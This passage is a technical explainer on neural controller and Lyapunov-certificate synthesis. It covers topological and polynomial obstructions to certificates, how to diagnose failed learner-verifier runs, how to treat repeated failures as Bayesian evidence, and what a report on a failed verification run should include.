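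Similar obstacles exist for safety. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives an example in the plane with dynamics dx/dt = x + u, where the input u must always have length 1 and the state must stay in the disc of radius 1. At each state on the edge, the input u = −x stops the motion and so keeps the state in the disc. But no continuous controller π can keep the state in the disc from every starting point. If one did, x + π(x) would never point outwards on the edge, so π(x) would point inwards there. A continuous field that points inwards all around the edge of a disc is zero somewhere inside, but π(x) always has length 1. The controller u = −x/‖x‖ does keep the state in the disc, but it is discontinuous at the centre.

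An engineer can apply such tests before training. They can only rule out a continuous controller, since a system that passes may still have none. Kvalheim points out that Jean-Michel Coron's stronger condition rules out some systems that pass Brockett's test.

### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

The obstacle can also lie in the certificate. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published an example with no controller to find at all:

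dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

The Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. With s = x²/(1 + x²), the rate of change of V is −2(s − sy + y²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane.

The reason is how far x can grow before it shrinks. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the explicit solution from the starting point (x₀, y₀):

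x(t) = x₀·e^(−t)·e^(y₀(1 − e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀·e^(−t).

From x = y = k, x climbs to e^(k − 1) by the time y has fallen to 1. For k = 10, that is e⁹, or about 8,100. A Lyapunov function V must be lower at the later point than at the start, so V(e^(k − 1), 1) < V(k, k) for every k above 1. If V is a polynomial, V(k, k) grows at most like a power of k, while V(e^(k − 1), 1) grows exponentially, so the inequality fails for large k. The exception is when V does not depend on x at y = 1, and then another ending value of y gives the same contradiction. The 2018 paper proves that no ratio of two polynomials works either.

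A search over polynomial certificates for the whole plane would thus fail at every degree, but the failure would not be evidence of instability. Close to the origin, a quadratic certificate is enough, because x² + y² decreases wherever y < 1. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a more general theorem that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions if it converges exponentially near its equilibrium. Most verifiers check only bounded regions, where this particular failure need not occur.

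For other systems, restricting the region doesn't help. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a stable system of degree seven with no polynomial Lyapunov function even near the origin. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler one of degree three and checked the proof in Lean. In polar coordinates, its distance r from the origin and its angle θ satisfy

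dr/dt = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), dθ/dt = r².

The state can move to about 34 times its initial distance from the origin, but each full turn reduces its distance to about 0.2% of what it was when the turn began.

Liu and Fitzsimmons proved that this system has no real-analytic Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the origin. A function is real-analytic if it equals its own power series near every point. Polynomials and tanh networks are both real-analytic, so a loop that trains tanh certificates can never prove this system stable right up to the origin, however large the network. Unlike with Brockett's integrator, the loop can succeed if the verifier leaves out a small ball around the origin, because a smooth Lyapunov function exists outside the ball and a large enough network can approximate it.

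Even with exact optimisation, a failed search doesn't necessarily show that the class contains no valid function. Sum-of-squares programs search only for polynomials whose conditions can be written as sums of squares, and some valid polynomials don't meet this requirement. In *Converse Results on Existence of Sum of Squares Lyapunov Functions*, Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system for which this search fails at a fixed degree, although a polynomial Lyapunov function of that degree exists.

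### Clues in the final rounds

A run ends with the same message for all of these causes, but the training loss, verdicts and counterexamples in the final rounds often differ, so they can help identify the more likely causes.

| In the final rounds | Likelier causes | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss stays above zero | Stuck training, a class that is too small or an impossible specification | Starting weights first, then the architecture, then the specification |
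| The loss reaches zero, but the verifier keeps finding new, real counterexamples | A limit that is too low or too little data | More rounds, several samples per counterexample, a margin in the loss |
| The loss reaches zero and the verdict is "unknown" | A weak verifier or too little time | Smaller boxes, a longer time limit, training against the verifier's bounds |

A positive loss is the hardest sign to interpret. In the small example, the single-ReLU network and the stuck two-ReLU network can both end with a loss of exactly 0.5, at x = −1. Retraining from new starting weights distinguishes the two cases, because it often fixes the stuck network but never the single-ReLU one.

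The stored counterexamples can sometimes prove that no suitable controller exists, although reaching the iteration limit doesn't prove this by itself. For each counterexample, the engineer can check whether any allowed input would meet the requirement there, regardless of the network. With the weak motor, no allowed input does so at x = 1, which is enough to prove that the specification is impossible. Two counterexamples together can show that a class of networks is too small. The example needs inputs of opposite sign at x = 1 and x = −1, which a single bias-free ReLU can't provide.

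Changing the architecture can mean changing only the certificate's network. In a simulated experiment on a system with two state variables, *PolarNet* replaced the network for the Lyapunov function in an earlier method and kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings. The original version failed to stabilise the system, but the new one succeeded. An ordinary network can learn a function with several local minima, which can make controller synthesis fail, while the function a PolarNet learns has only one local minimum. The evidence is a simulation, not a proof, but it shows that a poor certificate can keep the learner from finding a good controller.

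Zero loss may also not mean that the conditions are met. Peruffo and colleagues found that training a barrier function sometimes removed one of the loss terms by moving the boundary B(x) = 0 so that no samples were left in the band around it, where that term applies. Making the band wider or narrower didn't help. They solved the problem by rewarding samples that lie in the band and satisfy the condition, which draws the boundary back towards the data.

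An impossible specification does not always leave a positive loss, either. With the weak motor, the requirement can be met at any single state up to x = 0.933, since 1.5 · 0.933 − 0.4 is just under 1. If the verifier returns 0.85, 0.9 and 0.92 as counterexamples, the learner can correct each of them, and the run looks as if it only needs more time. A verifier that returns the worst violation would expose the problem in the first round.

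When a verifier returns "unknown", the rest of its output is worth checking. When Wang and colleagues checked a DDPG controller for a system with three state variables, the tool POLAR began to produce invalid numbers after three steps. A log that records only "not verified" would omit both this kind of breakdown and any spurious counterexamples from a δ-complete solver. Both belong in the last row of the table, because the candidate may already be correct.

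### Failed runs as evidence

A failed run does not prove whether a controller exists, but it can be evidence that none does. The more often the method succeeds when a controller exists, the stronger this evidence is.

Suppose ten independent runs with the same settings all fail. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10, which is below 5% when p exceeds 26%. With 95% confidence, the method's success rate on this problem is therefore below 26%. If 100 runs all fail, the bound drops to about 3%. A low success rate could mean that no controller exists, or that one exists but training rarely finds it.

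To say something about existence, we need a prior probability and an estimate of the success rate s when a controller exists. If no controller exists, every run of a sound procedure fails. If one exists, k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − s)^k. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(no controller exists, given k failures) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)^k).

| Success rate s when a controller exists | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | Failures needed to reach 95% |
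|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 99% | 2 |
| 46% | 65% | 86% | 5 |
| 5% | 51% | 54% | 58 |

Three failures of a reliable method are strong evidence that no controller exists, and three failures of an unreliable one are almost none.

The middle row uses a measured rate. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) tested several tools on 109 published systems, each with a Lyapunov function already known from the literature. The systems had no controller to learn, so the tools only had to find a certificate. Each tool had 300 seconds per system, and a timeout counted as a failure. Of the three neural tools, ANLC succeeded on 63 systems, Fossil on 50 and LyzNet on 44. Fossil, with a success rate of 46%, therefore failed on 59 systems that do have a certificate. SLyM, in which a language model proposes the form of the function and an optimiser computes the coefficients, succeeded on 92 and failed on 17. The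 success counts may be slightly too high, because Fu and colleagues accepted some candidates on the basis of numerical tests as well as proofs.

An average over many systems can mislead, however, because Fossil may succeed almost every time on some systems and almost never on others. If repeated runs on the same system always end the same way, the second and third failures add no information, and the probability that no certificate exists stays at 65% instead of rising to 86%. Failures with different architectures or verifiers are better evidence than the same number of failed restarts because they depend less on a shared cause.

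The rate also varies with the kind of problem. Fossil succeeded on only 12% of 600 computer-generated systems in the same comparison. The engineer can estimate s better by running the tool on a version of their own problem that is known to have a solution. In the small example, raising the motor's limit from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the task possible. If the same settings then succeed in nine runs out of ten, ten failures at 0.4 are strong evidence that no solution exists at that limit.

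Such an estimate will usually be too high, because problems get harder as they approach the point where they become impossible. The correct linear gains run from −0.6 to −0.5 with a limit of 0.6, but only from −0.51 to −0.5 with a limit of 0.51. A learner is then more likely to miss them, and a verifier has less margin. In the spacecraft experiments of Mandal and colleagues, all ten runs at 4 and 5 metres failed. A chain of controllers later covered greater distances, so the failures didn't show that the docking task was impossible.

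### Reporting a failed run

A failed proof can be misreported as a claim about the system. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros compute over-approximated reachable sets up to a chosen time and check whether any lies entirely inside the target region. If none does, they say that the system "fails to reach this region", and they note that related papers do the same. But the true reachable set may lie inside the region even when the computed one doesn't, or the system may arrive after the chosen time. It would be accurate to write "We could not verify that the system reaches this region".

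Readers can interpret a failed run only if they know what the procedure searched and how it stopped. A useful report gives

- the controller class, including biases and input limits, and the certificate class if there is one;
- the specification and the exact region, with any excluded ball;
- the verifier, its tolerances and its time limit per candidate;
- the number of independent runs, the limit on rounds and what was reused between runs;
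- the final training loss and the last verdicts, with real and spurious counterexamples counted separately;
- the success rate of the same settings on a similar problem with a known solution.

Some procedures can stop before reaching the iteration limit without a proof. *Neural-NPV Control* ends its first stage when fewer than 1% of the states from its counterexample search violate the conditions and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. A controller from such a run has passed a demanding test but is still unverified.

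For the small example, a report could read: "We ran the loop ten times, for 25 rounds each, with two bias-free ReLUs and interval arithmetic on four boxes. The verifier accepted no candidate. Six runs ended with a loss of 0.5 at one end of the interval, and four ended with zero loss and the verdict 'unknown'." A reader could infer that six runs probably got stuck in training and that the other four may already have found a correct controller.
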